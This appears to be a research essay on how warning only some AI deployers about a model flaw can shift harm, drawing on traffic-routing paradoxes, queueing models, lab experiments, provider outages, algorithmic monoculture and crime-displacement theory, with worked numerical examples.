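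The cautious drivers' average trip gets more than five minutes shorter. Nearly 10% of all drivers are still worse off, because other people now crowd onto their route on days when the alternative is bad, and they can no longer count on how long their trip will take. De Palma and colleagues measured each driver's gain as the number of extra minutes of certain travel time the driver would accept in exchange for the information. When half of the drivers were indifferent to risk and half were extremely averse to it, the total of these gains could be slightly negative, even though average travel time fell.

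When drivers can buy the information, fewer do so as the price rises, and the fraction of drivers who end up worse off shrinks. The buyers are moderately risk-averse, since the least risk-averse drivers take the risky route every day and the most risk-averse never do. A driver who is the only one to receive the information always gains, and gains more than she would if everyone had it.

The harm in this model comes entirely from drivers' dislike of unpredictable trips, so the model is not a general argument against informing everyone. If drivers cared only about average time, full information would save each of them about three and a half minutes, and with these numbers no other division of traffic would produce a lower average. Some AI deployers also dislike unpredictability. A hospital that sends every scan to human reviewers and plans its day around a fixed wait could be worse off if other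 hospitals sent their scans to the same reviewers whenever they heard of a problem with their AI model.

Warnings can also change how people drive. *Adverse Effects of V2V Adoption on Road Safety* (Liu, Brown and Paarporn, 2026) studies a system that detects accidents and warns only cars equipped to receive the warnings. Drivers choose between careful and reckless driving, and accidents become more likely as more people drive recklessly. An equipped driver who sees no warning concludes that the road is probably safer than usual, which makes recklessness more tempting.

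In the paper's numerical example, if this system shows drivers only one in twenty of the accidents it detects, the calculated chance of an accident is 23.0% until roughly four-fifths of cars have the equipment. The chance then rises to 23.8% as the remaining cars get it. If the system showed every accident it detected, the chance would be 21.2% with all cars equipped.

Liu, Brown and Paarporn proved that the risk never rises with the share of equipped cars if the operator picks the best display rate for each share. In the example, the best policy is to show no warnings when few cars are equipped and all warnings once enough are. So when total harm rises with coverage, changing the content or frequency of the warnings may work better than reducing the number of recipients.

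### Queues

Partial information has similar effects where people must decide whether to join a queue at all. *Efficient Ignorance* (Hu, Li and Wang, 2018) models a single server with informed customers, who know the current wait, and uninformed customers, who decide using only the long-run average.

As the informed share grows, both the number of customers served and social welfare can rise and then fall. Hu and colleagues studied the case where customers arrive exactly as fast as the server can handle them. They found that, under a mild condition, throughput (the number of people served per hour) always falls once more than 58% are informed. Throughput doesn't count waiting time, so 58% is not the share at which customers are best off. Their finding on welfare is less exact. When demand is far enough above capacity, welfare is always highest with some customers uninformed.

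In *Is information ignorance a strength?*, Wang explains why. Informed customers join when the queue is short, which matches demand to capacity. But they consider only their own wait, so enough of them can overload the server. Uninformed customers are reluctant to join a service that is usually busy, which leaves room for others. As more customers become informed, the uninformed eventually stop coming, and after that, informing more customers worsens the crowding. When demand is light, more information always helps.

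The effect of informing customers also depends on what they believe beforehand. In *Information Asymmetry in Queues with Strategic Customers*, Zheng and Hasenbein (2025) studied customers who can't see the queue and have to guess the arrival rate. If the manager also sets the entrance fee that is best for everyone, telling customers the true rate raises welfare unless they are generally pessimistic and some are extremely so.

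A human review desk is a queue of this kind, and it is most likely to be overloaded just after a warning. Telling every deployer how long the wait is would help on a quiet day. After a warning that affects many of them, telling only some might help more, though calculating how many from the model requires figures for demand and capacity.

### Informing some or informing all

In several of these models, as in the single-road result, informing some drivers can be better than informing all of them, which is the opposite of the common worry about partial information. On the motorway and the back road, the average rises as the share of drivers informed goes from 10% to 20%, and responding to that rise by informing everyone would make the average worse.

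These results don't make a general case for keeping people uninformed. Full information was as good as any partial share in Wu and colleagues' example, and in de Palma and colleagues' example it was the best option for drivers who cared only about average time. Where partial coverage was better, the margin was often small. In both the single-road example and the one with a motorway and a back road, the uninformed drivers are slightly worse off than they would be if nobody knew.

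Suppose deployers can respond to an AI warning only by switching to a shared fallback with little spare capacity. A sender who can reach only a tenth of them then has less reason to worry about overcrowding the fallback than a sender who can reach all of them.

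## Experiments on informed and uninformed travellers

Models of route choice assume that drivers know how often each set of conditions occurs and have settled into an equilibrium. Researchers test whether people behave this way by asking subjects in a laboratory to make the same trip many times and paying them more when their trips cost less.

Most of these experiments compare informing everyone with informing no one. Only *Congestion Information and Efficiency* set out to compare different shares of informed drivers. None of these experiments varied the accuracy of the information, so they provide no evidence on false alarms.

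### Informing everyone or no one

In 2014 Amnon Rapoport joined Lindsey and colleagues to test their two-route model. Each route could be in good or bad condition, and subjects played 80 rounds knowing the current conditions and 80 without knowing them. Information raised total cost when both routes were always good or bad together, and lowered it when their conditions varied independently. The model had predicted both results, so the experiment supports it more strongly than a single case of harm would.

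Wijayaratna, Dixit and colleagues (2017), in *An experimental study of the Online Information Paradox*, studied how news affects drivers when it arrives partway through a trip. They divided 144 people into groups of 12. Each group travelled from A to D on a network with two main routes, one through B and the other through C, and a shortcut from C to B. The shortcut normally cost 1 unit, but an incident raised this to 20 units in one round out of five. Subjects earned 45 units a round minus the cost of their trip, and collected their earnings from one randomly chosen round of each treatment, at 25 Australian cents a unit.

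For 20 rounds, subjects had to choose their whole route at the start. For another 20, everyone who reached C learned, before going on, whether the shortcut was clear. This information was always accurate.

Without news, the shortcut costs 4.8 units on average, and in equilibrium nobody takes it. Six drivers use each main route at a cost of 16 each, for a total of 192. With news, five of the 12 drivers take the shortcut whenever it is clear. This adds traffic to the roads from A to C and from B to D, which other drivers also need. Everyone's expected cost rises to 18, and the total rises to 216. This resembles Braess's paradox, in which opening a new road makes everyone's trip longer.

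The observed total rose from 210.6 without news to 219.2 with it, and it rose in 11 of the 12 groups. The increase was smaller than the model predicted, mainly because the uninformed subjects did worse than expected. In a typical round, one or two of them gambled on the shortcut. They did this less as they gained experience, and in the last three rounds the totals were 194.8 without news and 219.3 with it, a gap close to the predicted one.

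News generally lowered costs in rounds with an incident, because almost nobody then took the blocked shortcut. It raised costs in the other rounds, when drivers learned that the shortcut was clear. For AI deployers, a notice that a shared backup provider is working normally could do similar harm.

Other experiments found no such harm. Wijayaratna and colleagues describe a 2011 study by Lu, Gao and Ben-Elia that also used three routes and occasional incidents. In that study, news shortened trips and made them more predictable, but the benefit shrank when subjects also learned how they would have fared on routes they had not taken. In an experiment by Knorr and colleagues (2014), subjects chose between a toll road and a free road, and informing all of them did not significantly benefit any individual.

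Wijayaratna and colleagues accept that news during a trip usually helps. They chose their network because, in theory, it is an exception, so their result shows that the paradox can occur with real people but not how common it is.

### Information that people ignore or misuse

Ziegelmeyer, Koessler and colleagues (2008), in *Road Traffic Congestion and Public Information*, ran two experiments based on the bottleneck model, in which subjects chose when to leave for a common destination. The first experiment varied the cost of delay and how much subjects learned about departure times in earlier rounds. Travel costs were close to the model's predictions in every treatment, and the extra information made no visible difference. The second experiment had four times as many subjects, and they coordinated no worse.

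A simple rule, in which people repeat choices that have worked well for them, best described individual behaviour. People who learn this way make little use of figures about everyone else, which may be why publishing those figures neither helped nor hurt.

In Ashraf, Brown and colleagues' *Aggregate and individual effects of information in a coordination (traffic) game* (2023), information led subjects to switch roads more often but didn't generally raise their payoffs. Subjects who switched did better with information than without it, but switching tended to lower payoffs, which roughly cancelled out that benefit. Only subjects who had the information from the start of the game appeared to gain. Lindsey and colleagues' subjects also earned less the more often they changed route.

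One of Ashraf and colleagues' two studies matched each subject against a fixed record of choices by earlier players. A subject's switch couldn't crowd anyone else or provoke a reaction, so the subject was close to deciding alone, and information used well can never hurt someone deciding alone. Information still brought no general improvement, which suggests that people often use it badly even when their choices don't affect others.

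### Informing none, half or all of a group

*Congestion Information and Efficiency*, by the economists Charles Noussair and Liang Qiao, bears most directly on partial coverage. In the experiment, 48 groups of six people (36 groups in China and 12 in the United States) chose between two routes (Noussair and Qiao 2025, *Online Appendices to Congestion Information and Efficiency*). Each driver on route *a* paid one point for every driver on that route, and each driver on route *b* paid two. In each round, a driver earned a random "travel value" of 6 to 16 points, minus the cost of the route. Fourteen points were worth a dollar.

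Every group played 40 rounds with nobody informed, 40 with three drivers informed and 40 with all six informed, in an order that varied between groups. After each round, informed drivers learned how many people had taken each route. Uninformed drivers saw only their own earnings and didn't know their travel value, so they couldn't tell whether a bad result came from a crowded road or bad luck.

The group does best with four drivers on route *a* and two on route *b*, when everyone loses 4 points. This split is also an equilibrium, because anyone who switched would lose 5 or 6. Information therefore can't lead a group to a worse equilibrium, as it does on the motorway and the back road. It can only affect how reliably the group finds the best split. One driver on the wrong route raises the average loss to 4.5 points, and six drivers who each picked route *a* at random two-thirds of the time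 would lose 4.67 on average.

The table shows the average cost per driver in each group's first two blocks of 40 rounds.

| Drivers informed | First ten rounds | Last ten rounds | All 40 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.60 | 4.56 | 4.58 |
| Three | 4.57 | 4.44 | 4.52 |
| Six | 4.72 | 4.34 | 4.51 |

Informing everyone was worse than informing no one in the first ten rounds and better in the last ten. Both differences are statistically significant. Informing three drivers avoided the early harm and gave about half of the later benefit, but in these data its results do not differ significantly from those of informing everyone or informing no one. Some of those comparisons are significant when Noussair and Qiao analyse other subsets of the data. Over all 40 rounds, none of the differences in the table is significant.

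The ranking also varied by country. In the American groups, informing half of the drivers gave the lowest average cost early and late. In the Chinese groups, informing everyone was clearly best by the end. There were only 12 American groups, so the difference between countries may be due to chance.

An obvious explanation for the early harm is that informed drivers all react at once. Suppose three drivers take each route. Those on route *b* pay 6 and, if informed, can see that route *a* would have cost them only 4. If one of them switches, the group reaches the best split. If all three switch, all six drivers pay 6 on route *a*. In simulations by Noussair and Qiao, such swings were generally larger when everyone was informed.

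Their data support this explanation only weakly. *Congestion Information and Efficiency* (2025), an earlier version of the study, reports that how often groups over-reacted or under-reacted to cost differences depended little on how many drivers were informed. The best-fitting models instead assume that each driver recalls a few past rounds at random, typically two or three, and picks the route that did better in them. If all drivers can see the same short history, their memories will overlap, and that alone could lead many of them to choose the same route.

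The later benefit is clearer in the data. In the first block, fully informed groups had the best split in two consecutive rounds only 6% of the time early on, but 38% of the time in the last ten rounds. For uninformed groups, the figure rose only from 10% to 11%. Once a fully informed group found the best split, its members could see that nobody would gain by moving, so they often stayed put.

When half of the group was informed, informed drivers paid slightly less than uninformed drivers, 4.47 against 4.53 over all three blocks. The uninformed drivers' cost was within about 0.02 of what drivers paid when nobody was informed, so informing half of the group did not appear to harm the other half.

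Groups also did better in the uninformed rounds if they had already played with information. Their average cost in these rounds was 4.38 when they played them last and 4.59 when they played them first. Practice alone may not explain this, because costs in the other two conditions didn't fall significantly from the first block to the last. Groups that played the uninformed rounds last may have learned the best split while they could see the traffic and then kept to it.

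In a final block, drivers could choose to be informed at a randomly drawn price, which was sometimes negative. As a result, 17 groups had no informed drivers, 12 had one and 12 had six. Average costs did not differ significantly between these three sets of groups.

### Different information for different people

In Noussair and Qiao's experiment, informed drivers learned about past traffic. An experiment in Lu's *Persuade or Price?* (2025) is closer to a selective warning, because members of the same group received different information about current conditions before they chose. It therefore mixed the effect of who was informed with the effect of what they were told.

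Groups of five chose between two options. Option A paid either 30 or 10 points, with equal chances, and option B paid 30 points minus 5 for each person who chose it. When A paid 10, the group earned the most if two people chose B. The 85 subjects in this part of the experiment first played ten rounds knowing only the odds. In the next ten, a computer with access to A's value gave each person a private recommendation. If A was worth 30, it recommended A to everyone. If A was worth 10, it recommended B to two people and A to the other three.

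A person advised to choose B could be sure that A was worth 10. For a person advised to choose A, the chance that A was worth 10 was 37.5%. If everyone had followed the advice, exactly the right number of people would have chosen B.

Subjects followed about three-quarters of the recommendations. In rounds when A was worth 10, the average number choosing B rose from 1.73 without recommendations to 2.49 with them, which was above the best number. Ignoring advice to choose A was tempting because subjects lost so few points by doing so. If everyone else complied, choosing A earned 22.5 points on average and choosing B earned 21.25.

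Lu reports that the group's average total payoff fell from 92.8 to 87.3 points and concludes that the recommendations backfired. But the paper's figures for entry and payoffs imply a small rise, from about 97 to 101. When A was worth 30, fewer people chose B, which raised the total by about ten points in those rounds. When A was worth 10, the total hardly changed, because the number choosing B went from slightly too low to slightly too high. The experiment is good evidence that partly informed people can crowd a shared option, but not that the recommendations reduced total payoffs.

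### From repeated trips to rare warnings

The experiments give reasonable support to the theory that accurate information can raise total cost under particular conditions, but much weaker support to any rule about what share of people to inform. In Noussair and Qiao's comparison, which is the most relevant, the early harm from informing everyone was only 0.12 points, less than 3% of the average cost.

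The finding that the harm later turned into a benefit may not carry over to AI warnings. The subjects played 40 rounds with the same five people and saw the results after every round. A deployer may receive a particular kind of warning only once, and may not learn for weeks whether switching to a fallback was the right decision. The first ten rounds are therefore a better guide to AI warnings than the last ten. Even those are imperfect, because a deployer facing a new kind of incident has no earlier cases to learn from.

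It probably also matters whether the same people meet again. Lu put subjects into new groups every round, and when A was worth 10, the number choosing B tended to rise during the ten rounds with recommendations. Noussair and Qiao kept the groups fixed, and the groups moved towards the best split when everyone was informed. The experiments differ in other ways too. Deployers affected by one incident will often not be the ones affected by the next, so their situation is more like that of Lu's subjects.

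Deployers have some advantages over the subjects. Noussair and Qiao didn't let their drivers talk to one another, whereas firms can reserve capacity in advance or agree on who will use which fallback. Firms can also rehearse. Groups that had practised with information had low costs, which suggests that a drill might help even if deployers know little when a real incident comes, though the experiment wasn't designed to test this.

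Navigation apps could provide data on real trips, but comparing users with non-users would measure only the users' advantage. As in the example of the motorway and the back road, informed drivers can have quicker trips than other drivers even when the average trip time does not fall. To measure the effect on total delay, a study would have to vary the share of drivers using the app and time everyone's trips. For the same reason, if warned deployers lost less than unwarned ones in an incident, that would not show that the warning reduced total harm.

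## When warned deployers move to the same fallback

A deployer that hears of a flaw in its AI model is much like a driver who hears of an accident ahead. It can carry on as before or switch to a fallback, and other deployers that heard the same news may choose the same one. Whether this raises total harm depends largely on how much spare capacity the fallback has.

| In the traffic models | For AI deployers |
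|---|---|
| Routes | Models, providers, or safeguards such as human review |
| Traffic on a route | Requests sent to a provider, or cases sent to reviewers |
| Congestion | Waits and errors when a fallback runs short of computing capacity, reviewers or incident responders |
| An accident on one road | A flaw in one provider's model |
| Fog over every road | A failure that affects several providers at once |
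| An informed driver | A deployer that receives the warning |

### What carries over from roads

Like drivers, deployers mostly act in their own interest. A firm that moves its work to another provider has little reason to consider the delay this causes for that provider's existing customers.

Service also gets worse as use rises, because providers sometimes run out of capacity. OpenAI (2026) reports that on July 30 some ChatGPT conversations failed for almost an hour and a half because it didn't have enough capacity to process them. In another incident write-up, OpenAI says its cloud provider took one copy of a database offline for routine maintenance. Traffic moved to the remaining copies and overloaded them, and retries from OpenAI's internal services added to the load. This was congestion at a fallback, though all of it happened inside one company.

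Retries can make an overloaded computer service fail more abruptly than a busy road. Suppose a provider can answer 1,000 requests a second and its regular customers send 800. Warned deployers can add 200 requests a second without harming anyone. If they add 300, 100 requests fail in the first second. If customers resend every failed request one second later, the provider receives 1,200 requests in the second second and 2,000 in the tenth, when half of all attempts fail. The regular customers suffer as much as the newcomers, whether or not they received the warning.

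A single shock can also affect several providers. ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all failed on the morning of September 3, 2026, and Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, called it unusual for all three to go down at once. SpaceXAI, which develops Grok, confirmed an outage at its Memphis computing centre and apologised to its "impacted compute partners", according to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026).

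Anthropic, which makes Claude, may have been one of them. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company rents a SpaceX data centre, which is also in Memphis. Anthropic blamed an unspecified infrastructure issue for its outage, and Xinhua notes that no public information confirms a common cause. A deployer that kept Claude as its fallback for Grok would have had neither for part of that morning.

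Other features of the traffic models fit deployers less well. Anyone can use a public road, but a provider can reserve capacity for customers who have paid for it. This protects deployers that prepared and may leave the rest with no capacity. A provider can also take reserved capacity back. *SpaceX对外出租AI算力内幕曝光* (2026), an article from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, quotes Elon Musk as saying that SpaceX might need to take back the capacity it rents to Anthropic if computing power became extremely scarce.

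Deployers also switch more slowly than drivers, who can turn off at the next junction. A deployer may have to test the new model and get approval to use it. This delay leaves deployers exposed to the flaw for longer, but it also spreads out their arrivals at the fallback. Deployers that already connect to several providers through a gateway such as LiteLLM can probably move faster, so they are more likely to arrive together.

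The traffic models also assume so many drivers that no single one affects the traffic, whereas a few large firms may account for much of a provider's business. An accident also stays on one road, while attackers may follow deployers to their fallback.

### Learning of one more option

In the motorway example, drivers knew both roads and learned about the day's conditions. Recipients can also learn from a warning about an option they didn't know existed. Acemoglu and colleagues asked whether learning about new options can harm the recipients. They call it an informational Braess paradox when one group learns of extra routes, nobody else's knowledge changes, and the group's trips get longer.

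One of their examples, which has five stretches of road, works equally well with deployers after some rescaling. Suppose 1,700 small insurers have stopped using a flawed model and need another way to process claims. Each claim needs screening and then a sign-off. Two services offer screening, two offer sign-off, and a full-service desk does both. In the table, *n* is the number of insurers using a service, in hundreds.

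| Service | What it does | Wait in hours |
|---|---|---|
| Screener A | Screening | *n*/2 |
| Screener B | Screening | 3 + *n* |
| Reviewer pool | Sign-off | 4*n*/3 |
| Agency | Sign-off | 8, however many use it |
| Desk | Both | *n* |

A group of 1,300 insurers knows only of screener B, the reviewer pool and the desk. The other 400 know only of screener A, the agency and the desk. In equilibrium, the smaller group uses screener A and the agency, which takes 2 + 8 = 10 hours. In the larger group, 1,000 insurers use the desk and wait 10 hours, and 300 use screener B and the pool, which takes 6 + 4 = 10 hours.

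The larger group then learns about screener A from a warning. At current waits, a claim could go through screener A and the pool in six hours, so insurers switch to that route. The wait at screener A rises from two hours to three, and the wait at the pool rises from four to eight. Going through screener A and the agency now takes 11 hours, so the smaller group switches to the desk. In the new equilibrium, 600 of the larger group use screener A and the pool, and everyone else uses the desk. All 1,700 insurers wait 11 hours, an hour longer than before.

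No insurer can shorten its wait by ignoring the news. Going back to screener B and the pool would also take 11 hours, because the pool is now full of claims that came through screener A. Even if all 1,700 insurers knew about all five services, they would still wait 11 hours.

### Which networks are immune

Acemoglu and colleagues proved exactly which networks this paradox can never occur in, no matter how long the waits are or who knows what. These networks, called "series of linearly independent" networks, consist of one or more sections that everyone passes through in turn. Within each section, every route has at least one link that no other route uses.

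Without the desk, the insurers' network would meet the condition. Everyone would go through screening and then sign-off, and each service would be a separate link. The desk bypasses both stages, so the whole network becomes a single section and no longer meets the condition. In that section, the route through screener A and the pool has no link to itself, because another route pairs screener A with the agency and another pairs screener B with the pool.

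The condition works because, when informed users in an immune section move to a new route, at least one of the routes they leave gets no busier on any of its links. They could return to that route, so they can't end up worse off than they started.

When deployers each pick one fallback from a list of entirely separate providers, their network is immune. If the fallbacks share parts, immunity is not guaranteed. For example, suppose deployers can run either of two models in either of two data centres, or use an independent human desk instead. This network has the same structure as the insurers' network.

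Acemoglu and colleagues remark that few real road networks are immune to the paradox, so it is hard to rule out in practice. But their theorem shows only that every other network has some set of travel times that would produce it, not how common such travel times are. They also proved that the worst possible inefficiency is no greater when users know different routes than when everyone knows them all.

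A warning is safer for its recipients if it leaves them fully informed. When only one group lacks information and then learns of every route, the weaker condition that no two routes use the same link in opposite directions is enough to protect it. The insurers' network meets this condition. If the smaller group had known all five services from the start, the larger group's wait would have fallen from 11.6 hours to 11 when it learned of the rest, while the smaller group's would have risen from 9.2 hours to 11.

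### When everyone's costs count

Even an immune network protects only the people who receive the news. Roman and Turrini (2019), in *How does information affect asymmetric congestion games?*, looked at total travel time instead and found that no network with a choice of routes is immune.

Their proof needs only two routes. Suppose 100 clinics send scans to a contractor that always takes two hours. Another 100 clinics use a shared review desk, where the wait is one hour for every 100 clinics. The first group doesn't know about the desk. Its members wait two hours each and the others wait one, for a total of 300 hours. (The paper's text starts the first group on the wrong route, apparently by mistake, but its totals match this version.)

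If the first group learns of the desk, its members move there until the wait reaches two hours, and they gain nothing. The clinics already at the desk each lose an hour, and the total rises to 400.

Any network with at least two routes contains this one, so its shape alone cannot guarantee that information lowers total cost. This doesn't show that information usually raises total cost, because the result depends on costs that Roman and Turrini chose for the proof. In Wu and colleagues' example, where both routes were equally quick when empty, full information did no harm.

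The harm is also smaller if the newcomers belong to one large deployer that can split its work. A company that owned all 100 clinics in the first group would take into account that its own scans delay one another at the desk. It would do best to move only 50 clinics there, making the total 325 hours instead of 400. The total would still be above 300 because the company would ignore the delay to the desk's existing users.

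### A warning that recommends an alternative

A warning to stop using one model and switch to another gives its recipients both an alternative and a reason to adopt it on the same day. In the clinic example, recipients would tell a sender who checked on them that they were no worse off than before. The sender would find the harm only by asking the clinics that were already using the desk, which may never have received the warning.

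Even if only ten clinics switch to the desk, they save nine hours in total but add ten hours of waiting for its existing users. The contractor is slower, but its wait doesn't rise with use, so it is the better fallback for a large group. The best fallback for one deployer may therefore be a poor one to recommend to a hundred.

A sender can also name several alternatives, or give different recipients different ones. Even with private recommendations, too many subjects in Lu's experiment chose the option that could get crowded, which suggests leaving some margin. Asking the recommended provider beforehand how much extra work it can take would probably help.

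Crowding matters little if the flaw does far more harm than the wait. If the flawed model would harm each clinic as much as a 20-hour wait, moving all of them to a crowded desk is still a large improvement. Crowding is then a reason to spread recipients across fallbacks, not to withhold the warning.

### Overload between providers

People look for substitutes when a provider fails. IBTimes UK's *While ChatGPT Falters, Claude and Gemini Gather Steam* reports that searches for alternatives surged during a ChatGPT outage that lasted more than ten hours, and describes rivals as benefiting.

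When ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity all had problems on the same day in June 2024, DailyAI (2024) speculated that users leaving ChatGPT might have strained the others. The article also considered a simple technical fault.

The outages of September 3, 2026 look at first like a better case, because they came in the order one would expect if customers of the failed services had overloaded the ones still running. According to eWeek's *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*, Claude and Grok began to fail shortly after 9:25 a.m. Eastern Time, and ChatGPT followed at 10:43. Some Gemini users also reported slow or failed responses, though Google had not confirmed a widespread outage.

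But OpenAI attributed its first failure that morning to a routing error, which it fixed in about half an hour, and Xinhua gives no cause for a later period of errors. No company cited a rush of customers from a rival as a cause. A routing error can overload a service without any new customers. On July 14, for example, a configuration change sent ChatGPT's web traffic to too small a part of its capacity, and users had trouble for about 40 minutes (OpenAI, 2026).

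These cases therefore don't confirm that one provider's failure has overloaded another. In some ways, an outage tests other providers' capacity more severely than a partial warning does, because all of a provider's customers lose the service at once and many look elsewhere. A warning to a few deployers seems less likely to overload a large provider. It could more plausibly overload a small pool of human reviewers or incident responders.

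Neither these outages nor the traffic experiments show what happens when a warning leads some deployers to switch to a fallback. As with navigation apps, a direct test would have to vary how many deployers received the warning and count everyone's losses, including those of the fallback's existing customers.

### Many deployers, one model

A fallback with unlimited capacity can still cause harm if too many deployers adopt it, because they will then share its errors. Researchers call this algorithmic monoculture.

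Sharing a model doesn't by itself raise the expected number of failures. Suppose 100 deployers use two models, 50 on each, and each model independently has a one-in-20 chance of a serious new flaw in a given year. On average, flaws affect five deployers a year. If all 100 use the same model, the average is still five, but a flaw affects all 100 at once instead of 50.

Having all deployers on one model matters when help is limited. Suppose incident responders can assist only 50 deployers at a time, and a deployer affected by a flaw loses 1 if help comes immediately and 3 if it has to wait. The expected loss is 5.25 a year if the deployers are split evenly between models and 10 if they all use the same one. A warning that moves everyone from a flawed model to a sound one can therefore remove the current harm but leave the group more exposed to the next flaw.

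Kleinberg and Raghavan's *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) showed that monoculture can do harm even without a sudden failure. In their model, firms choose between evaluating job candidates independently and using a shared algorithm. Each firm may do better by adopting the shared algorithm if it is more accurate, yet the firms' hires can be worse overall when they all adopt it.

A small example with made-up figures shows how. Two employers each hire one of three applicants, one of whom is outstanding, and chance decides which employer picks first. A human recruiter ranks the outstanding applicant first 70% of the time, and the algorithm does so 80% of the time. When either doesn't rank her first, it is equally likely to rank her second or third. If each employer uses its own recruiter, one of them hires her 93% of the time. If both use the algorithm, this falls to 90%.

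The algorithm is better at each ranking, but when it puts her last, both employers miss her. A second recruiter would have given her another chance. But neither employer wants to return to its own recruiter alone, because that would lower its chance of hiring her from 45% to about 43%.

The people subject to these decisions can lose more than the deployers do. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) examines how often the same individuals get bad outcomes from every decision-maker. It found that systems trained on the same data reliably made this more common, while results for systems built on the same underlying model were mixed and depended on how developers had adapted it. Suppose three insurers use separate models that each wrongly reject 10% of valid claims, with independent errors. A person who tries all three has a one-in-1,000 chance of three wrong rejections. If all three switch to one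 shared model that wrongly rejects only 8%, that chance rises to 8%.

However, the more recent *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the largest possible loss of welfare in a hiring market where firms act on shared advice, and concludes that monoculture there "seems to not pose a grave risk". It leaves open how large the loss can be in other models of monoculture. Bad hiring advice is also less harmful than a security flaw, since an employer with a poor ranking loses one good candidate, while an attacker who finds a flaw in a shared model can use it against every deployer that has switched to it.

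## When attackers move to deployers that were not warned

An attacker who knows of a flaw that many deployers share can choose which of them to attack. When a warned deployer fixes the flaw, the attacker may give up or may move to a deployer that was not warned, which criminologists call displacement. In the example of Ana and Ben, displacement was complete, so warning Ana alone prevented no harm.

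Real attackers may be less persistent, and they can't always tell which deployers have fixed a flaw. Researchers studying car thieves, street criminals and payment fraudsters have found anything from very little displacement to enough to cancel most of the benefit of protecting some targets.

### Visible and hidden precautions

*Private security and the public safety* (Clotfelter, 1978) was an early discussion of how what is best for one potential victim of crime may not be best for potential victims as a group. *Individual Precautions to Prevent Theft* (Shavell, 1991) built a more detailed model around whether a thief can see a precaution before choosing a target. Iron bars on a window are visible from the street, but a thief finds a safe only after breaking in.

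Bars may send a thief to another house, which Shavell calls diversion. Bars and safes can also reduce how much a thief takes once he is inside. If most households have bars or safes, theft pays less everywhere and thieves do less of it, which Shavell calls deterrence. One household has almost no influence on how much theft pays in general, so it ignores deterrence when it decides what to buy.

Suppose each of 1,000 deployers has a 10% chance each year of an attack that costs $100,000, for an expected loss of $10,000. A visible safeguard costs $6,000 a year and persuades attackers to try someone else, though it doesn't stop one who persists. The first deployer to buy it avoids nearly $10,000 in expected losses, which is more than the safeguard costs, so the others buy it too. Once they all have it, no deployer is an easier target and the attackers spread out again. If a quarter of the attackers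 have given up, each deployer has an expected loss of $7,500 and pays $6,000 for the safeguard, for a total of $13,500, compared with $10,000 before anyone bought it. No deployer can safely stop paying, because the attackers would converge on it.

Now suppose each deployer expects to lose $10,000 to attacks, and a hidden safeguard that costs $3,000 would cut the damage from an attack by a fifth. A deployer that buys it alone reduces its expected loss by only $2,000, so it doesn't buy. If all of them bought it and half of the attackers gave up as a result, each deployer's expected loss would fall to $4,000. Including the safeguard, each would then bear a total cost of $7,000 instead of $10,000.

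Shavell proved the general version. Let *x* be what each household spends on precautions, *L*(*x*) the loss if a thief gets in, and *p* the chance that one does. When thieves cannot see precautions, a household acting alone treats *p* as fixed and minimises *pL*(*x*) + *x*. If the households decided together, they would account for *p* falling as they all spend more, so each would spend more than it does alone. When thieves can see precautions, a household also counts the benefit to itself of sending them to its neighbours, and it may spend too much or too little.

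Shavell calls minimising total harm the victims' collective goal. His own measure of social cost leaves out the stolen goods, because the thief now has them, and counts the thief's effort instead. That makes some sense for stolen televisions but less for AI misuse, where the harm to a patient whose records leak may have little to do with what the attacker gains.

Shavell also points out that people have a reason to make hidden precautions visible, for example by putting an alarm company's sticker on a car window. A deployer that announces it has patched a flaw does the same. The announcement may protect that deployer, but it also helps attackers rule it out as a target.

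### Two groups with unequal losses

Shavell's households are all alike, and all of them can take precautions. After a partial warning, only some deployers know they need them, and an attack may do far more harm at one deployer than at another.

Suppose attackers make 100 attempts to exploit a flaw, split evenly between two equally large groups of deployers. One group runs shopping assistants, where each successful attack does 0.5 units of harm. The other handles medical records, where each successful attack does 1.5 units. An attempt succeeds 10% of the time against an unwarned deployer and 2% of the time against a warned one. The attackers sell whatever access they get at a flat price, so they care only about their chance of success.

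With no warning, five attempts succeed in each group. The harm is 2.5 units among the shopping deployers and 7.5 among the medical ones, for a total of 10.

If a sender warns only the shopping deployers, and attackers can see that those deployers have hardened their systems, all 100 attempts go to the medical deployers. Ten succeed, and total harm rises to 15. If attackers can't see the hardening, the attempts stay evenly spread. One succeeds against a shopping deployer and five against medical ones, and total harm falls to 8.

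| Who receives the warning | Total harm if attackers can see the hardening | Total harm if they can't |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 10 | 10 |
| Shopping deployers | 15 | 8 |
| Medical deployers | 5 | 4 |
| Everyone | 2 | 2 |

An attempt against a hardened shopping deployer causes an expected 0.01 units of harm, while an attempt against an unwarned medical deployer causes 0.15. Moving 50 attempts from the first to the second therefore adds 7 units, raising total harm from 8 to 15. If each successful attack caused 1 unit of harm in both groups, visibly protecting either group would leave total harm unchanged at 10.

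These figures leave out the cost of hardening. If hardening costs each group 1 unit in total, warning one group adds 1 unit and warning everyone adds 2. Warning everyone is still best, with losses and hardening costs totaling 4. If hardening costs each group 3 units, even the hidden warning to shopping deployers does net harm, because it prevents only 2 units of loss. Warning everyone then gives a total of 8, the same as visibly protecting only the medical deployers.

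Warning the medical deployers halves total harm even though every attacker moves. *"Eggshell" Victims, Private Precautions, and the Societal Benefits of Shifting Crime* argues that, for crime in general, the people whom a crime would hurt most tend to take the most precautions, so precautions that merely shift crime may be more useful to society than the literature had assumed. But a warning may go to whoever has a contract with the sender, who is not necessarily the one with the most to lose.

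The example also assumes that attackers don't earn more from attacks that do more harm. If they did, they would all start with the medical deployers, and total harm without a warning would already be 15. Warning the shopping deployers would then add only the cost of hardening. A partial warning raises harm most when some targets can lose much more than others but attackers have no preference between them.

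### When some attackers give up

The example so far assumes that every attacker who meets a visible defence moves to another target. When the shopping deployers harden visibly, they turn away 50 attempts, and each attempt that attackers abandon instead of redirecting prevents 0.15 units of harm among the medical deployers. If attackers abandon half of the 50, total harm is 11.25 instead of 15. If they abandon two-thirds, it is 10, the same as with no warning. Above two-thirds, the warning lowers total harm even though it went to the group with less to lose. If hardening also imposes a loss of 1 unit on that group, attackers must abandon 80% of the attempts for the warning to break even.

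Whether deployers should hide their defences depends on the same fraction. If hidden hardening discourages nobody, then for the medical deployers visible hardening is better than hidden once attackers abandon more than 40% of the attempts it turns away. For the shopping deployers the threshold is 93%, because each attempt that moves goes to a medical deployer.

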